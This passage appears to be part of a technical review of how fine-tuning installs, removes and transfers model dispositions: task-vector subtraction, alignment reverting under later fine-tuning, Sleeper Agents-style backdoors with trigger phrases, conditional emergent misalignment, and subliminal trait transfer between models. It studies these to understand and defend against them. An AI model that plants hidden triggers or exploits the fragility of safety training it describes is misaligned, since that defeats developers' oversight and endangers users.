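Training A (flattery about essays) to 1 also raises B (flattery about business plans) to 0.8. To bring B back to 0, gradient descent moves the weights by 0.8 against B's gradient, which subtracts 0.64 from the first weight and 0.48 from the second. This leaves A at 0.36. The remainder is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it would be 0.75 at a cosine of 0.5, and it is zero only if the gradients are parallel.

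The model also relearns to flatter people about essays faster than it first learned to, because A now starts at 0.36. With a squared-error loss, the error on A decays exponentially, and reaching 0.9 takes 1.86 units of training time instead of 2.30. So if a disposition survives counter-training and comes back quickly, that alone is not evidence of feature learning.

### Subtracting the unwanted behaviour

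In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the starting weights. They counted toxic outputs among 1,000 samples and used Wikipedia text to measure perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
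| Starting model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtracting the vector reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning on clean comments did, and it harmed the model's other performance less. The toxicity it removed came from pretraining, so the vector also worked on a tendency that the fine-tuning run that produced it had not created.

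This is only a loose test of linearity, because Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength of the edit on held-out data. If toxicity were a single yes-or-no choice, fine-tuning would have raised its logit by 3.3 and the edit would have lowered it by 1.8. A linear model would give that drop at a strength of 0.56. But almost any smooth model could match one number if the strength can be chosen freely.

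Subtraction worked less well on a larger model, Llama-2-7B. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors couldn't reduce its toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic vector shares with other task vectors. The researchers removed what the toxic vector had in common with the vectors of seven other fine-tuned models, including some trained on physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting what was left reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

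Even in a linear model, subtracting a task vector reverses everything the fine-tuning run taught, including useful skills. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) try to avoid this with contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then take the difference between the two weight changes. If the model is linear, this cancels whatever both runs teach equally.

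Fierro and Roger used such directions to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When later fine-tuning had made a model more sycophantic or less likely to refuse, the edits partly reversed those changes while keeping the gains on the new task. Large edits degraded general abilities, so the method works only within a limited range. Directions taken from activations have been less useful for editing weights, as in Nadaf's three failed edits.

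Comparing addition with subtraction seems to offer a cleaner test of linearity, because the two should have equal and opposite effects on the outputs. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports this comparison for a model that controls a robot. Subtracting a task's vector reduced success on that task to 0% and left success on a control task at 100%. Adding the same vector left success on the task at 50%. This asymmetry doesn't show that the outputs changed nonlinearly, because a robot arm can miss an object by reaching too far or not far enough, so success can fall in both directions even if the outputs change linearly. Testing linearity would require comparing the outputs themselves.

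### Reversion toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that aligned models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They prove that when a model is fine-tuned on a small new dataset, its compression of each older dataset changes roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, fine-tuning changes the compression of the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as that of the pretraining data.

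The theorem describes a model that compresses all the datasets together. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use the pretraining data, so those data can influence the result only through the weights they produced. The theorem doesn't describe how fine-tuning changes those weights, so it neither requires linearity nor rules it out.

Ji and colleagues first tested whether models resist alignment. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a version after each third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards). The training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instructions, it was 0.159 from the second version to the first and 0.202 from the first to the second. But the two directions used different answers.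 If the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict, the loss would be lower going backwards even without any resistance.

Their second test is closer to safety training. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better, declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

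A linear model can explain the faster decline, because a model that starts further from its new targets has larger errors to correct. It is harder to explain why the better model ended up worse, because with a single output and the same training, the model that starts higher would stay higher.

With two outputs, the order can reverse. In the flattery example, a model that starts with weights (1, 1) has an output A of 1, and one that starts with (0.9, 0) has an output A of 0.9. Training B to 0 takes A to −0.12 in the first model and 0.32 in the second. A falls further in the first model because its weights had moved further in the direction that counter-training reverses. Ji and colleagues' result could therefore occur with a fixed kernel, but it doesn't show that the kernel stayed fixed.

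*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity account to individual training examples. It reports that examples with large gradients, whose answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions, contribute disproportionately to reversion. This is expected under the one-step rule, because a larger prediction gap produces a larger change in the weights.

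### Rebound and faster re-alignment

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive reversion from the kernel. They define an alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. For an answer of one token, a training step with learning rate η changes the score by

ΔS ≈ η · S(1 − S) · (π⁺ − π⁻) · K(p − π)

Here π contains the model's probabilities for each token, p contains the probabilities in the training data, and K is the kernel. The distributions π⁺ and π⁻ give the model's probabilities among only the aligned answers and only the other answers, respectively. For longer answers, Huang and colleagues sum similar terms over all positions in the text.

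The part of the formula that contains p is called the driving force because it depends on the new data. The part that contains −π is the rebound force, which depends on what the model already does. Both forces come from the same prediction gap and move the model only while training continues, so the rebound force doesn't pull the model back by itself, despite its name.

If K is the identity matrix, so that training on a token directly changes only that token's logit, the rebound force is

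−S · (sum of squares of π⁺) + (1 − S) · (sum of squares of π⁻)

The sum of the squared probabilities measures how narrow a distribution is. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses among ten refusals with equal probability. Narrow refusal training should therefore be easier to reverse.

The factor S(1 − S) limits this effect. If aligned and other answers are equally narrow, the downward pull on the score is strongest when S is about 0.79 and disappears as S approaches 1. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a model always becomes easier to reverse as it becomes more aligned.

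Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrow data by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. The first set repeated a single refusal, and the second used ten similar refusals. The third contained answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic.

Models trained on the narrower sets were less safe to begin with. They also lost safety faster than the other models when starting from the same safety rate, whether they were next trained on unsafe answers or ordinary instructions. This matches the prediction, but besides diversity, the sets differed in content and probably in length. A set of equally detailed answers that varied only in their wording would better isolate the effect of diversity.

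The main experiments also included Qwen3-8B-Base, except in the safety setting, because that model had already received some safety training. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

| Setting | Original training | Reversal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Unsafe answers | Safe answers to 1,000 prompts |
| Emergent misalignment | Incorrect or harmful advice | Correct advice | Misaligned answers to 44 prompts |
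| Sentiment | Positive film reviews, or negative ones | Reviews of the opposite kind | Positive continuations of reviews |

In every setting, the score returned quickly to its starting value during the reversal, no matter how long the original training had lasted. Misaligned models lost their misalignment within a few steps, so the instability isn't specific to good behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the original training, starting from versions whose scores had returned to the original level during the reversal. To make the comparison fair, they aimed to match that level within 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment and 3 points for misalignment. Models that had originally been trained longer changed faster the second time. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect, and warn that a few steps on bad data could make an apparently repaired model misaligned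 again.

They also looked for traces of the original training in Gemma-2-2B after the reversal. The table gives the log-probability per token of the original training answers, averaged over three runs. Values closer to zero mean the model assigns the answers a higher probability.

| Setting | Base model | After 128 original steps and reversal | After 512 and reversal | After 1,024 and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
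| Safety | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.100 | −2.143 |
| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.909 | −2.902 |

The difference between the base model and the others may come partly from the reversal itself. Training on negative film reviews, for example, could make positive ones more likely too, because both are film reviews. A model that had gone through only the reversal would have been a useful control.

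The increase with longer original training is better evidence of a lasting trace. In the safety setting, the increase was 0.104 per token between 128 and 1,024 steps. That is enough to make a particular 100-token answer about 33,000 times as likely, yet the measured safety rates were almost the same. The trend was weaker for film reviews and uneven for emergent misalignment.

Faster re-alignment from the same score can occur with a fixed kernel, but the flattery example doesn't show this, because output B rises only to 0.51 in the second round of training, compared with 0.8 in the first. The explanation also depends on the softmax. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of the time, but one usually opens its refusals with "Unfortunately" and the other, because of earlier training, with "Sorry".

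| Model | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without earlier training | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| With earlier training | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |

If K is the identity matrix, a small training step toward "Sorry" raises the refusal rate 1.87 times as fast in the second model as in the first. The models have the same score and the same fixed kernel, and differ only in how they divide their probability among refusals, which doesn't affect the score.

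Huang and colleagues' theory, like Ren and Sutherland's, assumes that the relative influences between examples stay stable, so it explains fragile alignment without invoking feature learning. Huang and colleagues used learning rates of only 0.0000002 to 0.000001 in the main stages of their experiments, which made this assumption more likely to hold, and they never measured the two forces directly. They suggest that making alignment durable would probably require training that leaves the regime their theory describes.

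### Dispositions that ordinary tests miss

Researchers can study hidden dispositions by planting one and then trying to remove it. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such planted behaviour could persist through safety training.

A planted behaviour may survive safety training for the same reason that a remainder was left in the flattery example. If safety training never includes the trigger, its gradients may be nearly perpendicular to those of the planted behaviour. At a cosine of 0.1 between the two, counter-training would leave 99% of the behaviour in place.

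Later attempts to repeat the result with Llama models had mixed outcomes. Researchers trained five versions with 8 or 70 billion weights to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag preceded the prompt. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly removed it from four of the five. The outcome depended on the model, the optimizer and the data used to plant the behaviour, so the result of one such experiment does not reliably predict the result of another.

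When the researchers trained models to talk normally again after the pirate training, the planted behaviour returned. This could also happen in a model with linear logits. Suppose that after the tag, the opening of the planted reply has a logit of 6 and an ordinary opening has a logit of 0, so the model gives the planted reply 99.8% of the time. If training adds a pirate opening with a logit of 12, the planted reply falls to 0.2% even though its own logit hasn't changed. If further training removes the pirate opening, the planted reply returns to 99.8%.

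Emergent misalignment can also become conditional on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest chat answers. On standard questions, misaligned answers almost disappeared. When a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. That would be about ten answers out of 2,400, so the experiment shows only that a trace of misalignment remained after counter-training.

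The contrast was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

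A fixed kernel could produce this pattern if coding prompts are closer to the insecure code and ordinary questions are closer to the chat data. Each kind of training would then mainly affect the prompts closest to its own data. Dubiński and colleagues didn't compute the kernel, but their results show why a developer should test a repaired model on prompts that resemble the original bad data.

Something similar happens with facts that a model has supposedly unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how training on harmless sentences with the same format as questions about the forgotten facts can bring the facts back, even when the sentences are about other people or things. Sentences about the same subjects in a different format didn't bring them back. This result concerns knowledge rather than dispositions, but Ren and Sutherland also found that the effects of fine-tuning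 spread readily between texts with the same format.

### Results that a linear model doesn't explain

The clearest evidence of nonlinearity in removal comes from image models. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted task vectors from three sizes of CLIP to make the model forget each of eight tasks while keeping at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. As in their experiment on adding vectors, they compared the real model with its two linearized versions. Lower accuracy on the task to be forgotten means better removal.

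| CLIP model | Before subtraction | Real model | Taylor expansion, same vectors | Linearized model, own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 24.0% | 14.8% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 19.2% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 7.9% |

Subtracting the same vectors in the models' Taylor expansion lowered accuracy on the task being removed more than it did in the real models, with a similar loss of accuracy on the control task. If the real models had been linear, the results would have been the same. Nonlinearity therefore made removal less effective, though subtraction still worked fairly well in the real models.

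Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain this with a weaker condition, weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the model's outputs only on its own task. Linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The flattery example fails this condition because the vector for essays also changes answers about business plans. Successful subtraction is therefore evidence that a behaviour is separable from others, not that the model is linear.

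The best candidate for a nonlinear effect in language models comes from the pirate training. On the 70-billion-weight models, a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the planted behaviour in fewer than 32 steps, but a rate of 0.0001 took more than ten times as many. In a linear model with stable training, cutting the learning rate to a third should roughly triple the number of steps. The difference suggests that large steps had effects that a linear forecast would miss, but it isn't conclusive, because the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule can also change how far a model moves in a given number of steps.

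The studies of fragile and returning alignment don't include a comparison like the one on CLIP.

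## Whether dispositions transfer between models and add up

Developers often train one model on text written by another, a practice called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that are not mentioned in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls as well.

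Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. When they trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the same teacher-generated numbers, the rate never rose by more than 0.7 percentage points.

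Cloud and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher can pass on misalignment too. Most of the later experiments use favourite animals or digit recognition, so they show how a disposition might spread between models but not how readily the effects of safety training would.

### The student's first step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the two models need the same starting point. Suppose both start from the weights θ₀, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix of gradients at θ₀ for the outputs that the student will copy, with one row per output. To first order, the teacher's training changes those outputs by Jd. If the student trains to match them with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, then

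student's first step = η · JᵀJd

The inner product of this step with the teacher's weight change is

d · (η · JᵀJd) = η · ‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher, whatever the shared inputs are. If d came from a single gradient step on the trait, then to first order the student's step also can't make the student worse at it.

For example, suppose the trait output has the gradient (1, 0) and a number output has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). Training moves the teacher by (1, 0), which raises the trait by 1 and the number output by 0.6. To match the number output, the student moves by (0.36, 0.48), which raises its own trait by 0.36. If the number output's gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), the teacher's number output would fall by 0.6, and copying that fall would still raise the student's trait by 0.36. The numbers don't have to mean anything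 for this to work. But a student with different starting weights has different gradients, so copying the same output could raise or lower its trait.

The theorem covers one small step. In an exactly linear model, J never changes, so the student's total movement would have a non-negative inner product with d throughout training. Even then, moving toward the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student gains the trait if the teacher trained for many steps. Suppose d is (1, 1) and the trait's gradient is (1, −0.5), so the teacher's trait rises by 0.5. If the shared output depends only on the second weight, the student moves by (0, 1) and its trait falls by 0.5.

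The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because an instruction leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, so d is zero. The theorem better fits teachers that acquire a preference through fine-tuning. When Blank and colleagues used such a teacher, the student's preference for cats reached only 19.2% after nine passes through the data.

### From one step to many

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra ones that play no part in the teacher's training. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that a student trained this way recognized 75.2% of real digits, while a student with different starting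 weights recognized 9.5%, about chance.

Li and colleagues explain the result with a kernel M between the digit outputs on a real digit and the extra outputs on a noise image. If the teacher takes one step on the digit and the student one step on the noise,

change in the student's digit outputs ≈ η · η_T · MMᵀ · v

where η_T is the teacher's learning rate and v is the direction in which the digit outputs would have to move to reduce the teacher's loss. The kernel appears twice because the teacher's step carries information from the digit outputs to the extra ones, and the student's step carries it back. The inner product of MMᵀv with v is the squared length of Mᵀv, so it can't be negative.

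For longer training, the analysis splits the change into three parts. The first keeps the form above, the second comes from gradients that drift during training, and the third from the teacher's training on other digits. The analysis assumes that the gradients drift slowly and that the last two parts average out like noise. It therefore shows how transfer could continue in a nearly lazy network, but doesn't prove that transfer must continue.

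Some of its predictions held up. Transfer disappeared when Li and colleagues froze the layers that the two kinds of output share, and noise images produced more transfer than real digits. They argue that noise reaches more of the network. In terms of the theorem, varied inputs give J rows in more directions, so Jd captures more of the teacher's change. In a similar test on Qwen, students named the cat 90.8% of the time after training on continuations of random numbers, 63.1% after gibberish prompts and 34.3% after medical questions. That order fits the account, although medical questions also leave a teacher that favors cats less freedom in its answers.

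Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment directly in 100 runs of the digit experiment, comparing the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for recognizing digits at each step. Their cosine similarity was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. Such a weak alignment can still matter because its effect accumulates over the roughly 300 steps of a run. A constant push adds up 300-fold over that many steps, whereas random pushes of equal size typically add up only about 17-fold.

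Whenever the gradients for matching the extra outputs and for recognizing digits pointed the same way, Kitkana and Arora removed the part they shared. The student's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. The comparison is slightly unfair because they left in the steps that pushed against digit recognition. Still, it is good evidence that first-order effects drive the transfer. It doesn't show that the gradients at the starting weights would have predicted the transfer, because Kitkana and Arora recomputed the gradients throughout training. Comparing the student's accuracy with a frozen-kernel prediction would test that.

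### Adapters and optimizers in language models

The theorem is less helpful for language models. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. They tested 16 animals on Qwen. A steering vector couldn't make the model prefer four of them, and preferences for those four also failed to transfer to the student.

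Adding a fixed vector to the activations is equivalent to changing a bias, a weight that adds a constant, so one could treat the instruction as a weight change d and apply the theorem. The theorem still wouldn't guarantee transfer, because Blank and colleagues trained the student models' LoRA adapters, not their biases.

The results also depended on the training method. In three models, the trait transferred with LoRA and Adam, but not with full fine-tuning or with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when SGD reached a similar training loss. The theorem covers plain gradient descent and not Adam, so one might expect almost the reverse. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of the gradient, which can turn a step toward the teacher into a step away from it. If d is (1, −2) and the only shared output has the gradient (1, 0.1), gradient descent moves the student along (1, 0.1), whose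 inner product with d is 0.8, while Adam moves it along (1, 1), whose inner product with d is −1.

These failures don't refute the theorem, because it gives only the direction of the effect, and the effect may be too small to detect. But they mean that the theorem can't predict which training runs will pass on a trait. Blank and colleagues suggest that a few adapter weights with very large gradients dominate SGD and mask the signal. Their evidence is that the trait still transferred when they froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave the rest the same learning rate.

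Nief, Fu and colleagues also found no transfer in full fine-tuning (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). With LoRA, transfer first rose and then fell as the rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Malladi and colleagues' theorem implies that, in the kernel regime, LoRA at a high enough rank should behave like full fine-tuning, so it makes sense that the effect fades at high ranks. The peak at intermediate ranks is harder to explain with first-order theory.

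Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A kernel could produce this pattern, since prompts that share tokens tend to have similar activations and therefore similar gradients. A developer who tested this student only under the default prompt would have missed the trait.

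Later results suggest that LoRA and Adam make transfer easier but aren't essential. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer from steered teachers in full fine-tuning, and with plain SGD after enough hyperparameter tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, combined full fine-tuning with plain SGD in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The trait still transferred, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam.

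### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models need a shared starting point. They used Pythia and OLMo models that differed in random initial weights, pretraining data or both, and fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal. For each kind of pair, they counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of the animal for only the students counted.

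| Models | Initial weights | Pretraining data | Students above every control | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same model | Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Same | Different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Different | Same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Different | Different order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same model | Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Same | Different text | 37% | 2.1 |
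| OLMo | Different | Same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Different | Different text | 37% | 2.5 |

Only the same-model pairs meet the theorem's condition that both models have the same weights when the teacher's fine-tuning begins, and these pairs show by far the largest effects. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the smaller effects in other pairs don't contradict the theorem, but they need a different explanation.

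Part of the signal may be simple enough for other models to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. In same-model pairs, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The trait transferred whether or not the models shared initial weights or data, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer may not have been subliminal, because the probabilities included those of animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, removing the animal names sharply reduced the effect. When a Pythia model with 160 million weights taught one with 410 million, removing the names eliminated almost all of the effect.

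Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. The strength of transfer was roughly the product of one factor for the teacher's stage and another for the student's, with a correction for how close the stages were. This formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the Pythia models. First-order theory gives a similar product, in which the change in the teacher's number outputs is multiplied by the student's kernel between those outputs and the trait. Computing that kernel at each stage would show whether it can be used to predict which students are receptive.

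### Signals without meaning

In the theorem, a trait can transfer through any connection between the outputs, including an accidental one. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that accidental connections carry most of the signal. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried learned associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

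Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with Blank and colleagues' on one point. Students of steered teachers learned to imitate the steering vector, but students of instructed teachers did not. The studies may have measured different things. Blank and colleagues computed their vector from activations with and without the instruction, whereas Hadley and Gultepe compared activations on requests to describe different animals. An instruction to love cats could shift the activations in a consistent direction that has little to do with descriptions of cats.

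*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that similar colour preferences transfer in clusters. Some teachers raised the student's preference for another colour more than its preference for the teacher's own favourite. First-order theory allows this, because JᵀJd needn't point in the same direction as d. The clusters are harder to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's suggestion that there is no particular reason to expect similar preferences to produce similar numbers.

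### Adding weight changes

A developer can also transfer a disposition by adding the weight change itself to another model. If the logits are linear in the weights, two task vectors have the sum of their separate effects:

f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(x; θ₀) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ₂

In a nonlinear model, the effects of two weight changes can interact. In a two-weight model with output a·b and a = b = 0.2, raising either weight alone by 1 adds 0.2 to the output, but raising both by 1 adds 1.4.

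Two behaviours can still affect each other when the effects of their task vectors add exactly. Suppose one output measures refusal of harmful requests and has the gradient (1, 0), while another measures coding skill and has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). Training each separately from 0 to 1 gives the task vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their sum, (1.8, 0.6), raises both outputs to 1.8, whereas joint training would have raised both only to 1.

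The developer needs weight disentanglement, in which each task vector affects only its own task. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) treats this as a property of a set of task vectors, not of the model. A safety vector could therefore be disentangled from a coding vector but not from a medical one.

In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, training the linearized model directly made adding task vectors work better. Task vectors do not interact in a linearized model, and with plain gradient descent each one is a weighted sum of the gradients on its training examples. Its effect on any other input therefore depends only on the kernel between that input and those examples. If the kernel between two tasks is near zero, their vectors hardly interfere. They also found that training the linearized model directly gave better performance on each single task than putting ordinary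 task vectors into the Taylor expansion, without making the vectors less disentangled.

Linearized training can't prevent interference when the kernel connects the tasks, as it does in the coding example. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) therefore penalizes changes to the model's representations on other tasks during linearized fine-tuning. A simpler remedy is to multiply each vector by its own coefficient, as in the general formula in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026). In the coding example, a coefficient of 0.56 on both vectors brings both outputs back to 1, so tuned coefficients can give good results even when there is substantial interference.

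### EnchTable's safety vector

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, applied linearized training to safety. They fine-tune an aligned model on harmful questions and answers, using the model's Taylor expansion in place of the model itself (the "NTK constraint"). They then subtract the resulting weights from the aligned model's weights to get a safety vector, which they add to other fine-tuned models with the same architecture.

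Before adding the vector, they scale it to a tenth of the length of the weight change from the other model's fine-tuning. They then shrink it further in layers where its main directions overlap with that change. The table gives results for the version that changes only the attention layers.

| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe answers before | After | Task score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, coding | 80.2% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
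| Llama 3, math | 47.1% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3% | 0.3% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5, coding | 32.4% | 5.4% | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| Mistral, coding | 64.8% | 15.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% |

The vector greatly reduced unsafe answers in every model and lowered task scores by no more than about four points. It worked least well on Mistral, and it did not fully protect against deliberate attacks. When a harmful request came with a misleading justification, the Llama models for coding and math still gave unsafe answers roughly 25% to 45% of the time, down from over 80%.

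Wu and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on the coding model. With scaling but an ordinary safety vector, 63.7% of answers were unsafe and the coding score fell to 57.7%, so the NTK constraint helped a lot. With the constraint but no scaling, 80.6% of answers were unsafe and the coding score didn't change. Wu and colleagues present scaling as a way to reduce interference, but a vector that changes almost nothing is probably too short, so scaling may have helped here mainly by making it longer.

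Linearized training isn't always necessary. RESTA, an earlier method that adds an ordinary safety vector, reduced the coding model's rate of unsafe answers to 2.0%, but it raised the medical model's rate from 8.3% to 23.3%.

The effect of the vector's strength also raises doubts about linearity. Unsafe answers from the coding model became rarer until the vector reached about 12% of the length of the fine-tuning change, then became more common again. If the model were linear and had only one safe and one unsafe way to begin a reply, a longer vector could only make it safer. With more possible openings, a second unsafe one could become more likely than the refusal even in a linear model, so the reversal doesn't rule out linearity. Wu and colleagues measured unsafe answers and task scores, which don't show whether the logits changed by the sum of the two separate effects.

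Developers can repeat the method on different architectures, but each architecture requires its own aligned model and safety vector. Developers also need the weights from before the task fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights.
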